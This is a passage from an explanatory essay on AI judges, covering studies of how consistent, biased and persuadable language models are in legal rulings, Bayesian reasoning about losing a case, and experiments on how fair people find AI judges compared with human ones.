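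Consistency is easy to measure because a court can run the same case again. If a judge gives opposite answers to identical cases, at least one answer is wrong, unless the law allows both. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by dismissing every builder's claim.

Exonerations come closest to a definitive check on court rulings. DNA tests have proved that courts convicted innocent people, but they help only when physical evidence has survived and somebody has kept looking. They reveal few of the guilty people whom courts acquitted. Most contract disputes have no equivalent test, so the builder would need something like a forgotten recording on the owner's phone to check the ruling.

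Volokh's panel of experts is another substitute, and a test in contract law resembled it. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports that 16 law professors answered 40 questions and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This result is impressive, but explaining contract law to students doesn't involve deciding which witness to believe, as judging a case can.

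The builder can judge the ruling's accuracy only from the AI judge's written reasons. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) suggests these may not help her much. Human annotators scored a model's reasoning in 60 attempts to predict how the European Court of Human Rights had ruled. They rated the reasoning about equally comprehensive whether or not the prediction matched the court's ruling (the correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance). The study was small, and comprehensive reasoning isn't the same as sound reasoning. Still, if trained readers can't use thoroughness to tell right answers from wrong ones, the builder probably can't either.

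### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

Even a controlled experiment may not show who judged better. In 2016, the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn turned the Perišić case into a mock appeal for 31 US federal judges. Each judge was given either a sympathetic defendant, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or an unsympathetic one, who ridiculed the tribunal. Each also received an earlier decision that pointed towards either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's character was not supposed to matter, but the judges were more lenient to the sympathetic man. They did not measurably follow the earlier decision, although it was legally relevant.

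Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, now an old model, running each of the appeal's four versions 25 times. It tended to follow the earlier decision, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier decision supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. GPT-4o never wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result it had announced, but three judges did, perhaps because they had only an hour.

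Posner and Saran find "no objective standard" for deciding whether GPT-4o or the human judges did better. GPT-4o seems to have done better if accuracy means following the law. But they point out that it ruled much like a group of law students who had taken the same test, and that hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. They also think it can be a strength that human judges depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result.

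The comparison with students is weaker than the paper suggests, because students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at ignoring a defendant's character. The earlier decision was only persuasive, not binding, so a judge who declined to follow it had not necessarily made a legal error. Two experts could therefore read the same rulings and count different mistakes, which matters for any claim that an AI judge is "95 percent accurate". The experts would probably disagree less about the builder's signature than about an unsettled question of war crimes law.

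GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents, since the trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words. Posner and Saran therefore repeated the experiment 14 times, mostly with newer models. In 12 of these runs, the model still ruled more like the students than like the judges. Gemini 3 Pro, which read the documents in full, followed the earlier decision, ignored the defendant's character, and differed from the human judges even more than GPT-4o had. But Llama 4 Scout was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, and in one run GPT-4.1 tended to rule contrary to the earlier decision. Because models differ in these ways, a losing party can infer little about one AI judge's accuracy from evidence that another is accurate.

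### Details that should not matter

People can detect some mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a court changes only a defendant's gender and gets a different sentence, at least one of the two sentences is wrong. Volokh proposed this test for race, and Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version in *LLMs on Trial*.

The researchers started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, which gave them 177,100 versions. Some details concerned the defendant or victim, such as wealth, education or ethnicity. Others concerned the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court had broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases in which the law made the detail relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case. They then asked 16 models to sentence the defendants.

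On average, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15 percent of cases. Some of these changes were random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. But 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis also showed consistent biases more often than chance would explain. The defendant's wealth affected the sentences that many of the models gave. When gender mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and when household registration mattered, people from the countryside tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

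Hu and colleagues also compared the models' sentences with those Chinese courts had actually imposed. The average gap was about 65 months, so these models predicted the courts' decisions poorly. The models that came closer to the real sentences were also more biased, probably because they partly reproduced human judges' prejudices. A builder who hears that an AI judge is accurate should therefore ask what the testers compared it with.

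In the audit, newer and larger models were no fairer than older and smaller ones. But most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering, so the audit is weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026. The audit was also about prison sentences, where a judge picks a number from a wide range. The AI judge in the builder's case only had to allow or dismiss a claim, which leaves less room for small biases to show.

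### The better advocate and the first word

The builder might suspect that she lost because the café owner had better help. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much an advocate's skill affects an AI judge. The study used 15 real appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing ability wrote arguments for both sides. 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, read one argument from each side and named a winner.

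Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored advocacy. The strongest advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time against the weakest, depending on the judge. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1, the largest commercial models in the test, it won between about 66 and 79 percent of the time.

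This isn't entirely bad, because a judge should be open to a better argument. Human judges might also have favoured the stronger advocate, but nobody tested them on the same arguments. However, the AI judges seem to have responded partly to something that people don't value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, whereas neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates' judgments are not a very reliable standard, though, since they agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

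The effect of which side goes first is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. This changed the winner in 11 percent of trials for a newer version of Gemini 3 Pro, between 14 and 18 percent for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58 percent for the least stable small model. When the large commercial models repeatedly decided the same cases without any arguments, they gave their usual answer between 89 and 97 percent of the time, so randomness probably doesn't explain all the changes.

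The researchers also showed models their own earlier ruling together with an argument against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason at length, changed its ruling 55 percent of the time, compared with only 11 percent when it saw the argument without the earlier ruling. GPT-5.1 and Gemini were much steadier. Courts sometimes let parties comment on a draft judgment, and a model that changes its rulings this easily might do so because the builder objected, whether or not her objection was valid.

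These were unusually hard cases, in which experienced judges had disagreed. A model that gives inconsistent answers on them might still be reliable in an easier case, such as one about a missing signature. Companies have also released stronger models since. But the builder doesn't know whether her case was easy or hard, and she can't tell from a single ruling whether the model would have picked a different winner with the order reversed.

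### What the builder should believe

Suppose the builder does know how accurate her AI judge is. How far should losing change her mind? The figures here are invented for illustration.

Before the ruling, the builder is 80 percent sure that she ought to win. If 100 builders are equally confident and their confidence is justified, 80 of them should win and 20 should lose. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time will correctly reject 19 of the 20 bad claims and wrongly reject 4 of the 80 good ones. That leaves 23 losers, of whom 19 deserved to lose. A builder who loses should therefore think there is an 83 percent chance that the ruling was right.

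More generally, if she is sure to degree *p* that she should win and the judge has accuracy *a*, the chance that a ruling against her is right is

(1 − *p*)*a* / [(1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *a*)].

| How sure she was that she should win | Judge right 85% of the time | Judge right 95% of the time | Judge right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
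| 95% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

If a builder is 80 percent sure of her case and a judge that is right 85 percent of the time rules against her, she should be only slightly more inclined to believe the ruling than to doubt it. If she was 85 percent sure, she should think the ruling is as likely to be wrong as right. Losing gives people who feel certain of their case little reason to think they were wrong unless the judge is extremely accurate.

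She may also be more confident about one issue than another. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that the conversation took place but only 81 percent sure that spoken approval was enough, which makes her about 80 percent sure of her claim as a whole. If the judge is right about such legal questions 95 percent of the time, its ruling that a signature was needed should leave her 82 percent sure that it was right on that point. A finding that the owner never spoke would leave her only 16 percent sure that the judge was right. But the AI judge found only that she had not proved the conversation, and she can believe that without doubting her memory. A court that wants her to accept the result might do well to explain its ruling on the signature first.

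In reality she won't know the judge's accuracy. Suppose she thinks the AI judge is equally likely to have an accuracy of 95 percent or 60 percent. Her chance of losing was 23 percent with the better judge and 44 percent with the worse one. Losing is therefore evidence that she had the worse judge, and the probability she gives to the better one should fall from 50 percent to 34 percent. The chance that the ruling was right is then only 46 percent.

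The café owner should draw the opposite conclusion. If she was also 80 percent sure that she should win, her victory should raise her belief in the better figure from 50 percent to 58 percent. The two women now disagree more about the judge than they did before the ruling, even though both reasoned correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to a human judge, but the builder might start with more trust. Suppose she was 90 percent sure that a human judge was right 95 percent of the time, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that the lower figure was correct. Losing would reduce her confidence in the higher figure only from 90 percent to 82 percent. She should then think there was a 73 percent chance that the ruling was right. So she could sensibly believe a human's ruling and doubt an AI's, even if the two judges were equally accurate. Such doubts could partly explain why people rate AI judges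 as less fair.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction and equally accurate in every kind of case. Neither assumption is likely to hold in the builder's case. When the only evidence is one person's word against another's, the burden of proof makes judges more likely to reject true claims than to accept false ones. An honest builder therefore has somewhat more reason to doubt the factual result than the table implies.

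### Overrating one's case

The builder's 80 percent may be too high. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes experiments in which students negotiated over a real injury claim from Texas. The experimenters randomly assigned students to play the claimant or the defendant, gave both sides the same documents, and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Students playing the claimant still predicted about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant. The maximum award was $100,000.

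The students seem to have read the evidence in their own favour. When they learned their roles after reading the documents, 6 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent when they knew their roles from the start. The builder also knew her role from the start, and she has real money at stake and has told her story many times.

In the invented calculation, such bias would lead losers to underrate an accurate judge even if they reasoned correctly from their initial confidence. Suppose 100 builders are each 80 percent sure they deserve to win, but only 50 do. If the judge is right 95 percent of the time, 95 percent of the losers deserved to lose, but each loser will put the chance that they deserved to lose at 83 percent.

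Babcock and Loewenstein found that negotiators settled much more often when researchers asked them to list the weaknesses of their own case. An AI judge could ask the builder to do this before ruling. She might then be less surprised to lose, though she might also feel the judge had made her argue against herself.

People may also forgive a machine's mistakes less easily than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, on matters such as how well students would do in business school. People who had watched the model make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The builder thinks she has just watched an AI judge make a mistake, so she may lose more faith in it than the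 calculation justifies.

Later research found that people don't always distrust algorithms. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people making numerical estimates relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. The builder might therefore trust an AI to add up her invoices but not to decide whether she was telling the truth. None of these experiments involved losing a lawsuit, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be in court.

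### Publishing a judge's record

A trustworthy record could make a big difference in principle. In the invented example, the builder who was unsure of her judge should put the chance that it ruled correctly at 46 percent. If somebody convinced her that it was right 95 percent of the time, she should raise that to 83 percent.

A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because it might come mostly from undefended claims for unpaid bills. She would need to know how accurate the AI judge is in contested building disputes. The court should also report separately how often the AI judge wrongly rejects claims and how often it wrongly allows them. For questions of fact, the testers could withhold conclusive evidence from the AI judge, as Volokh suggested. They would need cases the model had never seen, because published cases and their outcomes may have been in its training data, as Posner and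 Saran warn.

The AI judge could also report a confidence level with each ruling. That would help only if the confidence levels were well calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the rulings given 90 percent confidence proved correct in tests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of tools that predict reoffending report calibration, even though researchers in that field can check the predictions against what happened afterwards.

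A court could also run the builder's case through the AI judge 100 times, swapping the order of the arguments, and tell her how often she lost. If she lost every time, she could stop wondering whether the order had decided the case. If she lost 55 times, an honest court would have to tell her that she had nearly won, and she would find it very hard to treat the matter as settled. People who lose before a human judge don't get this information, because the judge can't hear the same case afresh each time.

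Someone other than the company selling the AI should do the testing. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes a test environment for leading models that the judiciary itself would control. Judges can now avoid these models, try them through personal accounts, or use whatever their legal research services include. Judicial control would make the testing independent of the seller, but the builder might doubt the neutrality of a court that had already spent money on an AI judge. She might have more confidence in auditors whom builders' and consumers' groups had helped choose.

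This may or may not change losers' minds. The job seekers in the hiring experiment responded to error rates, but they had not just lost a case. Publishing examples of an AI judge's mistakes might also put people off it, as watching a model's mistakes did in the forecasting experiments, although a percentage in a report is less vivid than a wrong answer. The court should probably show the builder the record before it hears her case, because at that point she has no more reason than the café owner to look for faults in it.

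## How fair people find AI judges compared with human ones

A court could try to make losers trust its AI judge by simply telling them that it is accurate. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this in two vignette experiments, in which participants read versions of a short story that differ in one or more details and rate what happened. In the story, a man lost a case before either a person or an algorithm, and participants were told that whoever decided it was very good at the job. They still thought the procedure was less fair when the algorithm had decided. Chen and colleagues call this difference the human-AI fairness gap.

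### John Smith loses three times

The story has three versions, all about John Smith, aged 25. In one, he buys a $2,500 camera online, thinks the lens has a smudge, and goes to arbitration when the retailer refuses a refund. The arbitrator has to decide whether there is a smudge and whether it discolours his photographs. In another, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. He asks for bail because his family needs his income, and the decision depends on whether he would flee or commit another crime before trial. In the third, he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who has a heart attack and dies. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries between five and fifteen years.

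John loses in every scenario: he is denied a refund, denied bail or given the maximum sentence. Since the result is just as bad for him under either kind of judge, it can't explain why people rated one kind as fairer. But without a version in which John wins, we can't tell whether the fairness gap is wider for losers than for winners.

Each participant read one version of one story. Besides the kind of judge, Chen and colleagues varied whether John had a hearing. In a hearing before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this let the algorithm assess his credibility and emotions. The researchers also varied interpretability, meaning how well a person can follow the reasoning behind the decision. In the interpretable version, the judge worked through a flowchart, so anyone could retrace the steps and see how a different fact would have changed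 the result. In the other version, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair. Among the 1,710 Americans who took part in September 2020, those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average. In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points.

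A gap of that size is real but modest, because people who read the same story gave widely different ratings. Based on the spread of the 2021 ratings, if you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about a human judge would have given the higher rating about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap.

### Whether the kind of case matters

In the 2020 study, the kind of case affected ratings more than the kind of judge did. A human arbitrator who refused John his refund scored about 3.6, while an algorithm that gave him fifteen years in prison scored about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. The ratings could also differ because John might have been right about his camera, whereas he had admitted the robbery. The builder's claim is much more like the refund case, so people might doubt the fairness of her loss whether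 a human or an AI decided it.

The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. Chen and colleagues thought people might mind an algorithm more when the stakes were higher and the decision called for moral judgment. They report no evidence of this, since the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out such an effect. The gap for sentencing could plausibly be anything from a quarter of a point smaller than the gap for the refund to about two thirds of a point larger.

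Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, did find that the kind of case mattered. People trusted human judges more overall, and they trusted an algorithm especially little when a case was emotionally complicated rather than technically complicated or simple. Differences in study design could explain why the two results differ. Yalcin and colleagues deliberately varied the emotional difficulty of a case and asked about trust, whereas John's three cases differ in many ways at once, including how much sympathy he deserves, and the question was about fairness.

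If emotional cases are the hard ones for an AI judge, the builder's claim falls between the easy and hard cases. The meaning of the signature clause is a technical question, but the ruling also leaves her feeling that a machine has called her a liar.

### Making up the difference

In the 2021 study, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.30. Together they added about 0.58 points, almost exactly the size of the fairness gap between human and AI judges. Chen and colleagues call making up the difference this way "algorithmic offsetting".

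The table adds up these average effects, starting from a human judge who holds no hearing and whose decision nobody can follow.

| Points above or below a human judge with neither | Neither | Hearing only | Interpretable only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 0 | +0.29 | +0.30 | +0.58 |
| AI judge | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

Participants rated an AI judge that held a hearing and explained its decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues also compared these two groups directly and found no significant difference. When the human judge also held a hearing and explained the decision, participants rated the human 0.58 points fairer than the AI. Nothing tested in the experiment closed the gap between human and AI judges who followed the same procedure.

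How much this helps a court depends on what litigants would get otherwise. Judges decide some small claims from written documents alone, and an AI judge that heard every claimant and followed a visible flowchart might seem just as fair. It might compare even better with having no judge at all, since Chen and colleagues point out that cheap AI judges could let more people bring their disputes to a public court. But a litigant who already has access to a patient human judge would be giving up some perceived fairness.

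The sums in the table assume that a hearing raises an algorithm's rating as much as a human's. In both studies it raised the human's rating more, by 0.47 points compared with 0.13 in 2020 and by 0.36 compared with 0.23 in 2021, though neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the studies, with more weight on the larger one, suggests that a hearing adds about 0.17 points less for an algorithm than for a human, a result on the edge of statistical significance. So people do value a hearing before an AI judge, but they may well value it less than one before a human. Interpretability had no consistent difference in effect, since it helped the algorithm more in 2020 and the human more in 2021.

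About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had been given a hearing, so the average probably understates how much a hearing mattered to those who noticed. A litigant who had spent an afternoon answering a machine's questions would almost certainly know they had been given one.

Interpretability may be harder to provide than a hearing. In these experiments it meant that people could retrace how the judge had reached the result, which is different from receiving written reasons. A language model can write the builder a clear opinion, but she could not follow its calculations the way she could follow a flowchart. By this definition, her AI judge belongs in the "hearing only" column, where the fairness rating is about 0.29 points below even that of the human judge with neither feature.

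People can also exploit a method that everyone can follow. Chen and colleagues imagine a system that fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily because such cars tend to go faster. A reckless driver who knew this could avoid the heavier fine by repainting a red car black, without slowing down. This risk is smaller when the judge considers only legally relevant facts, such as the car's speed.

### Where the half point comes from

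To learn why participants thought the algorithm less fair, Chen and colleagues asked them four more questions. They asked how often, from 0 to 100 percent of the time, the judge decided correctly, whether the judge had considered all the relevant facts, whether the judge had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments.

The researchers used the answers from the 2021 study in a mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through each of several routes. As an invented example, suppose people think the algorithm is right 10 percentage points less often than the human. Suppose also that, among people who read about the same kind of judge, fairness ratings are 0.02 points higher for each extra percentage point of estimated accuracy. The analysis would then attribute 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 points of the fairness gap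 to beliefs about accuracy.

In the real data, accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 percent, understanding for 12 percent, and voice for only 2 percent. Chen and colleagues describe accuracy and thoroughness as "hard" factors, on which machines can improve, and understanding and voice as "soft" factors, on which humans might have a lasting advantage. If they are right, the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as people learn how good AI judges are.

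The percentages assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both participants' beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings, which Chen and colleagues say nobody can check. Participants were randomly assigned a kind of judge to read about, but how accurate they believed that judge to be was not random. People who dislike computers, for example, might rate an algorithm low on both accuracy and fairness without either opinion causing the other. The analysis adjusted for participants' general trust in legal authorities, but it could not adjust for every such factor. Chen and colleagues also needed a further technical assumption because the four beliefs can affect one another, so the percentages are not separate shares of a single total.

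The order of the questions makes this worse. Participants rated fairness before accuracy, so someone who had just called the algorithm unfair might have given it a low accuracy score to be consistent. Their view of its fairness would then have affected their accuracy rating.

The tiny figure for voice doesn't show that voice is unimportant. Participants read the same information about whether John had a hearing for both kinds of judge, so they had little reason to think he had more opportunity to speak before the human. They were also guessing how John felt, which is different from whether they would feel heard themselves. Having a hearing also clearly raised fairness ratings.

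### Told that it is accurate, and doubting it

The bail story described the judge and the algorithm in the same words, as able to predict whether people would flee or reoffend "to a very high degree of accuracy". If beliefs about accuracy explain part of the fairness gap, people must still have rated the algorithm as less accurate.

Participants may not have believed the description, which would be reasonable, because a sentence in a story is not evidence and most people have seen companies exaggerate what a computer can do. They may also have interpreted "very high" differently in the two versions, as good for a machine in one and good for an experienced judge in the other. Or they may have accepted that the algorithm was usually right but doubted that it was right about John. In each case, a published record of tested rulings should help more than an assurance alone.

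Evidence that an AI judge is accurate would have less effect on people's views if they gave it a low accuracy score mainly to express dislike. In the hiring experiment, job seekers who knew each system's error rate still wanted a human involved, which gives some reason to think that dislike, or at least something other than doubt about accuracy, plays a part.

In the mediation analysis, people rated AI judges 0.59 points less fair than human ones, and 0.42 points of that gap remained after removing the part that passed through beliefs about accuracy. If this estimate is right, people who thought an AI judge was exactly as accurate as a human one would still rate it almost half a point less fair. Some of the remaining gap might disappear if they also thought the AI judge was thorough. Still, this is evidence that people want more from a court than a correct ruling, at least judging by how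 they react.

### Reasons addressed to one person

An AI judge that can't offer a flowchart can still give reasons. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested how much reasons help, using decisions by public authorities instead of courts. The 4,250 participants, recruited in Germany, all read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to a centre closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate applying for a master's course in psychology.

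Each story ended with the authority's decision, which either had a human signature or said that the process had been fully automated. Some people read only the result. Others also read either that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations" or what the general criteria for such decisions were. The remaining two groups read the criteria and how they applied to the case. In the daycare story, one of these groups read that the mother had received no offer because the centres she had chosen had no free places. The other read that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

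When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones on a seven-point fairness scale, which happens to match the gap in the American bail study. Giving the cause of the decision reduced the gap to 0.17, and explaining what would have changed the result reduced it to 0.21. Vaguer reasons made people think better of both kinds of decision but left a gap of nearly half a point or more.

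Explaining the reasons for a particular decision narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions, raising fairness ratings by 0.8 points for human decisions and 1.2 for automated ones. An automated decision with such an explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a human decision without one. The gap almost vanished in the story about the master's course but remained at 0.26 points or more in the daycare story.

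This is more encouraging for AI judges than the American result, in which interpretability helped both kinds of judge about equally. A likely explanation is that one study gave people a flowchart and the other gave them a reason. A flowchart shows that somebody could work out how the decision was made, whereas a reason tells people what decided their own case. People may assume that a human official had a reason even when the letter doesn't give one, and be less willing to assume the same of a machine.

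The German decisions were also easy to explain, because a daycare centre either has a free place or does not. Henning and Langenbach caution that reasons may work differently when a decision is contested or calls for discretion. An AI judge could explain the signature rule to the builder as clearly as the daycare letter explained the lack of places. Explaining why her word was not enough to prove the conversation would be much harder, because any explanation has to weigh her honesty against the owner's.

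An AI judge might also have to be careful about telling the builder what would have changed the result. People thought the two kinds of specific explanation equally fair on average, but in the daycare story they preferred the plain cause. Telling the mother that she should have looked further from home may have sounded to them like blame. "You would have won if the owner had signed" is useful advice for the builder's next job, but she might also hear it as blame.

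The sentence about applicable regulations raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it told people almost nothing. An authority can apparently make itself seem somewhat more legitimate with an empty phrase. Chen and colleagues worry that courts could do the same with soothing but false explanations, so a smaller gap in perceived fairness doesn't prove that an AI judge has become fairer.

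### Which part of the work a machine does

People may object more to automating some parts of a judge's work than others. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying it out, for example by writing and issuing the ruling. In 2021 they asked 269 people in Lithuania which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure a fair verdict at each stage.

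For gathering information, 40 percent chose the middle level, where a computer finds material and highlights what is relevant for a human. At each of the three later stages, only 17 to 21 percent chose the middle level, and a low level was the most popular answer. On the five-point scale, people wanted about half a point less automation at these later stages than for gathering information, and their answers hardly differed among the three. Barysė and Sarel had thought people might trust an algorithm most with analysis, which computers are supposed to excel at.

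The respondents were not hostile to technology. On seven-point scales, they rated their trust in legal technology at 4.7 on average and its advantages over how courts work now at 5.1. They seem to have liked it as a research tool. An AI judge does all four parts of the work, so these answers suggest that most respondents would think it less fair than a human judge who used a computer to find documents.

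The middle level, however, meant different things at different stages. For carrying out a decision, it meant the computer would go ahead unless a human vetoed it in time, which takes far more power away from the human than highlighting documents does. Some of the difference between stages may therefore come from the options offered. The study also used a convenience sample, recruited partly through a legal news site, Facebook groups and personal contacts.

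Lawyers, about a fifth of the sample, agreed with other participants about the first three stages but wanted even less automation in carrying out decisions. They may know something about rulings that other people don't. Barysė and Sarel also mention the possibility that lawyers want to protect the income they earn by influencing what judges write. Either way, lawyers' opinions could affect how people react to losing, because many people learn what a ruling means from their lawyer. If the builder's lawyer tells her that no proper judge would have decided the case that way, a clear explanation from the AI judge may not help much.

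### Who is comparing, and with which judges

The fairness gap also depends on what people think of human judges. Henning and Langenbach mention studies in which people preferred automated decisions to human ones, for example in traffic control and university admissions. People who expect a human judge to be prejudiced against them might similarly prefer an AI judge.

In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) looked for differences between Black, Hispanic and White Americans in how they see judges' use of AI. They recruited 600 people from each group and asked half of them about bail and half about sentencing. The judge in the story was always human, and relied on personal expertise, on expertise together with an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. The last version comes closest to an AI judge, but people may also have disapproved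 of a paid judge leaving the thinking to a machine. That objection would not apply if the court had openly given the job to an AI.

On a five-point scale of procedural justice, the judge who relied on expertise scored 3.44 and the judge who relied entirely on AI scored 3.21. The gap probably understates how much people disliked the judge who relied on AI, because three of the four questions behind the score were about judges in general. Participants also chose words such as "honesty" or "biased" to describe what they had read, with a point added for each positive word and subtracted for each negative one. On this measure, the judge who relied on expertise scored 7.2 and the one who relied on AI scored 1.4. The drop was larger for sentencing than for bail, which supports the idea that the kind of case matters.

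Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants were more open to AI in court. The study's average ratings support this for sentencing but not for bail. The table shows how much lower each group rated the judge who relied entirely on AI than the judge who relied on expertise.

| Gap in procedural justice (five-point scale) | Bail | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 0.39 | 0.10 |
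| Hispanic participants | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| White participants | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Black participants had the smallest gap of the three groups for sentencing and the largest for bail. They also gave higher ratings on average than the other groups, but this was partly because they rated the judges who used no AI more highly, so it is weak evidence about their view of AI. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may have welcomed a limit on judges' discretion in sentencing, where many people believe judges have treated Black defendants more harshly. This is plausible but doesn't explain the bail result, since judges have discretion over bail too. Each average comes from only about 100 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

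The study also found that participants who thought judges had more trust in AI tools tended to trust the tools more themselves. For each extra point of trust that participants attributed to judges, White participants' own trust was about 0.4 points higher and Black participants' about 0.6 points higher. If people are influenced by what they think judges believe, a court might reduce the fairness gap by having its human judges publicly endorse its AI judge. But people may instead assume that judges share their opinions, in which case an endorsement would change little.

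### From a reader's rating to a loser's reaction

These people spent a few minutes reading about a stranger's case and had lost nothing themselves. Like the onlookers in Thibaut and Walker's experiments, they may have overlooked things that would matter a lot to the builder. It is hard to say whether this makes the fairness gap look too small or too large. Readers never feel the frustration of losing to a machine, which could make the gap look too small, but they also never get to explain their side to one at length, and some of them may be reacting only to the strangeness of the idea.

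They also rated fairness rather than acceptance. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) criticise researchers for using words such as "perception", "trust" and "acceptance" interchangeably although they refer to different things. In the Swedish classroom experiment on discussion, acceptance rose by less than an eighth as much as perceived fairness did. If fairness affected acceptance as weakly in court, a fairness gap of 0.58 points would lower acceptance by less than a tenth of a point. If acceptance fell by as much as fairness, it would drop by 0.58 points. Both drops are small compared with the 2.4 points by which an unwelcome result lowered acceptance in the first Swedish experiment, but the range is too wide for a court to predict whether it would face many more appeals.

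Most participants took part online. Chen and colleagues matched their samples to the American population by age, gender, race and politics, and Henning and Langenbach did much the same in Germany with age, gender and education. But people who answer online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than the average litigant, which could make the gap in perceived fairness look smaller than it would be in a courthouse. The wider field has similar limits. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60 percent of the studies they reviewed were surveys and only 12 percent were survey experiments, and that the United States alone accounted for 28 percent.

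The AI judges in these stories are also dated. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a capable language model. Their algorithm transcribed what John said and produced a decision. A current model could look at his photographs, ask him when he first noticed the smudge, and answer each of his arguments in writing. That might remove much of the doubt about thoroughness and some of the doubt about understanding, which together made up a large part of the gap. But many people have now caught a chatbot presenting made-up information as fact, so their doubts about accuracy may have grown. A more recent study by Fine and colleagues still found a gap, but it concerned a tool that a human judge consults.

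In a better test, some people would argue a case before a working AI judge and read its ruling, while others would do the same before a human judge who followed the same procedure. Researchers would tell both groups how often their judge had been right in earlier cases, and ask them to estimate the judge's accuracy before they learned the result. That would show how much of the gap in perceived fairness comes from people disbelieving the accuracy figures, which a court can address, and how much would remain if they believed them.

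## Whether a human's final say closes the gap

A court can also use a hybrid procedure, in which an AI recommends a ruling and a human has the final say. For example, human arbitrators approve the American Arbitration Association's AI-drafted awards. People rate AI judges about half a point less fair than human judges. If a human's approval closed that gap, a court could keep much of the AI's speed, and the builder would have somebody to hold responsible for her loss.

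### A brief look is enough

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. The team included all three researchers behind the John Smith stories, and the decisions again concerned sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants read about either a human judge who used no algorithm, an algorithm that decided without human oversight, or a human judge who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority. In a seminar of the same name, Hermstrüwer (2026) explained that the human judge, with or without an algorithm, reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly.

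Participants again thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. But they rated the hybrid procedure just as fair as the human one, even when the human's review was brief. A hearing and a clear method together had achieved less for an AI judge in the earlier experiments.

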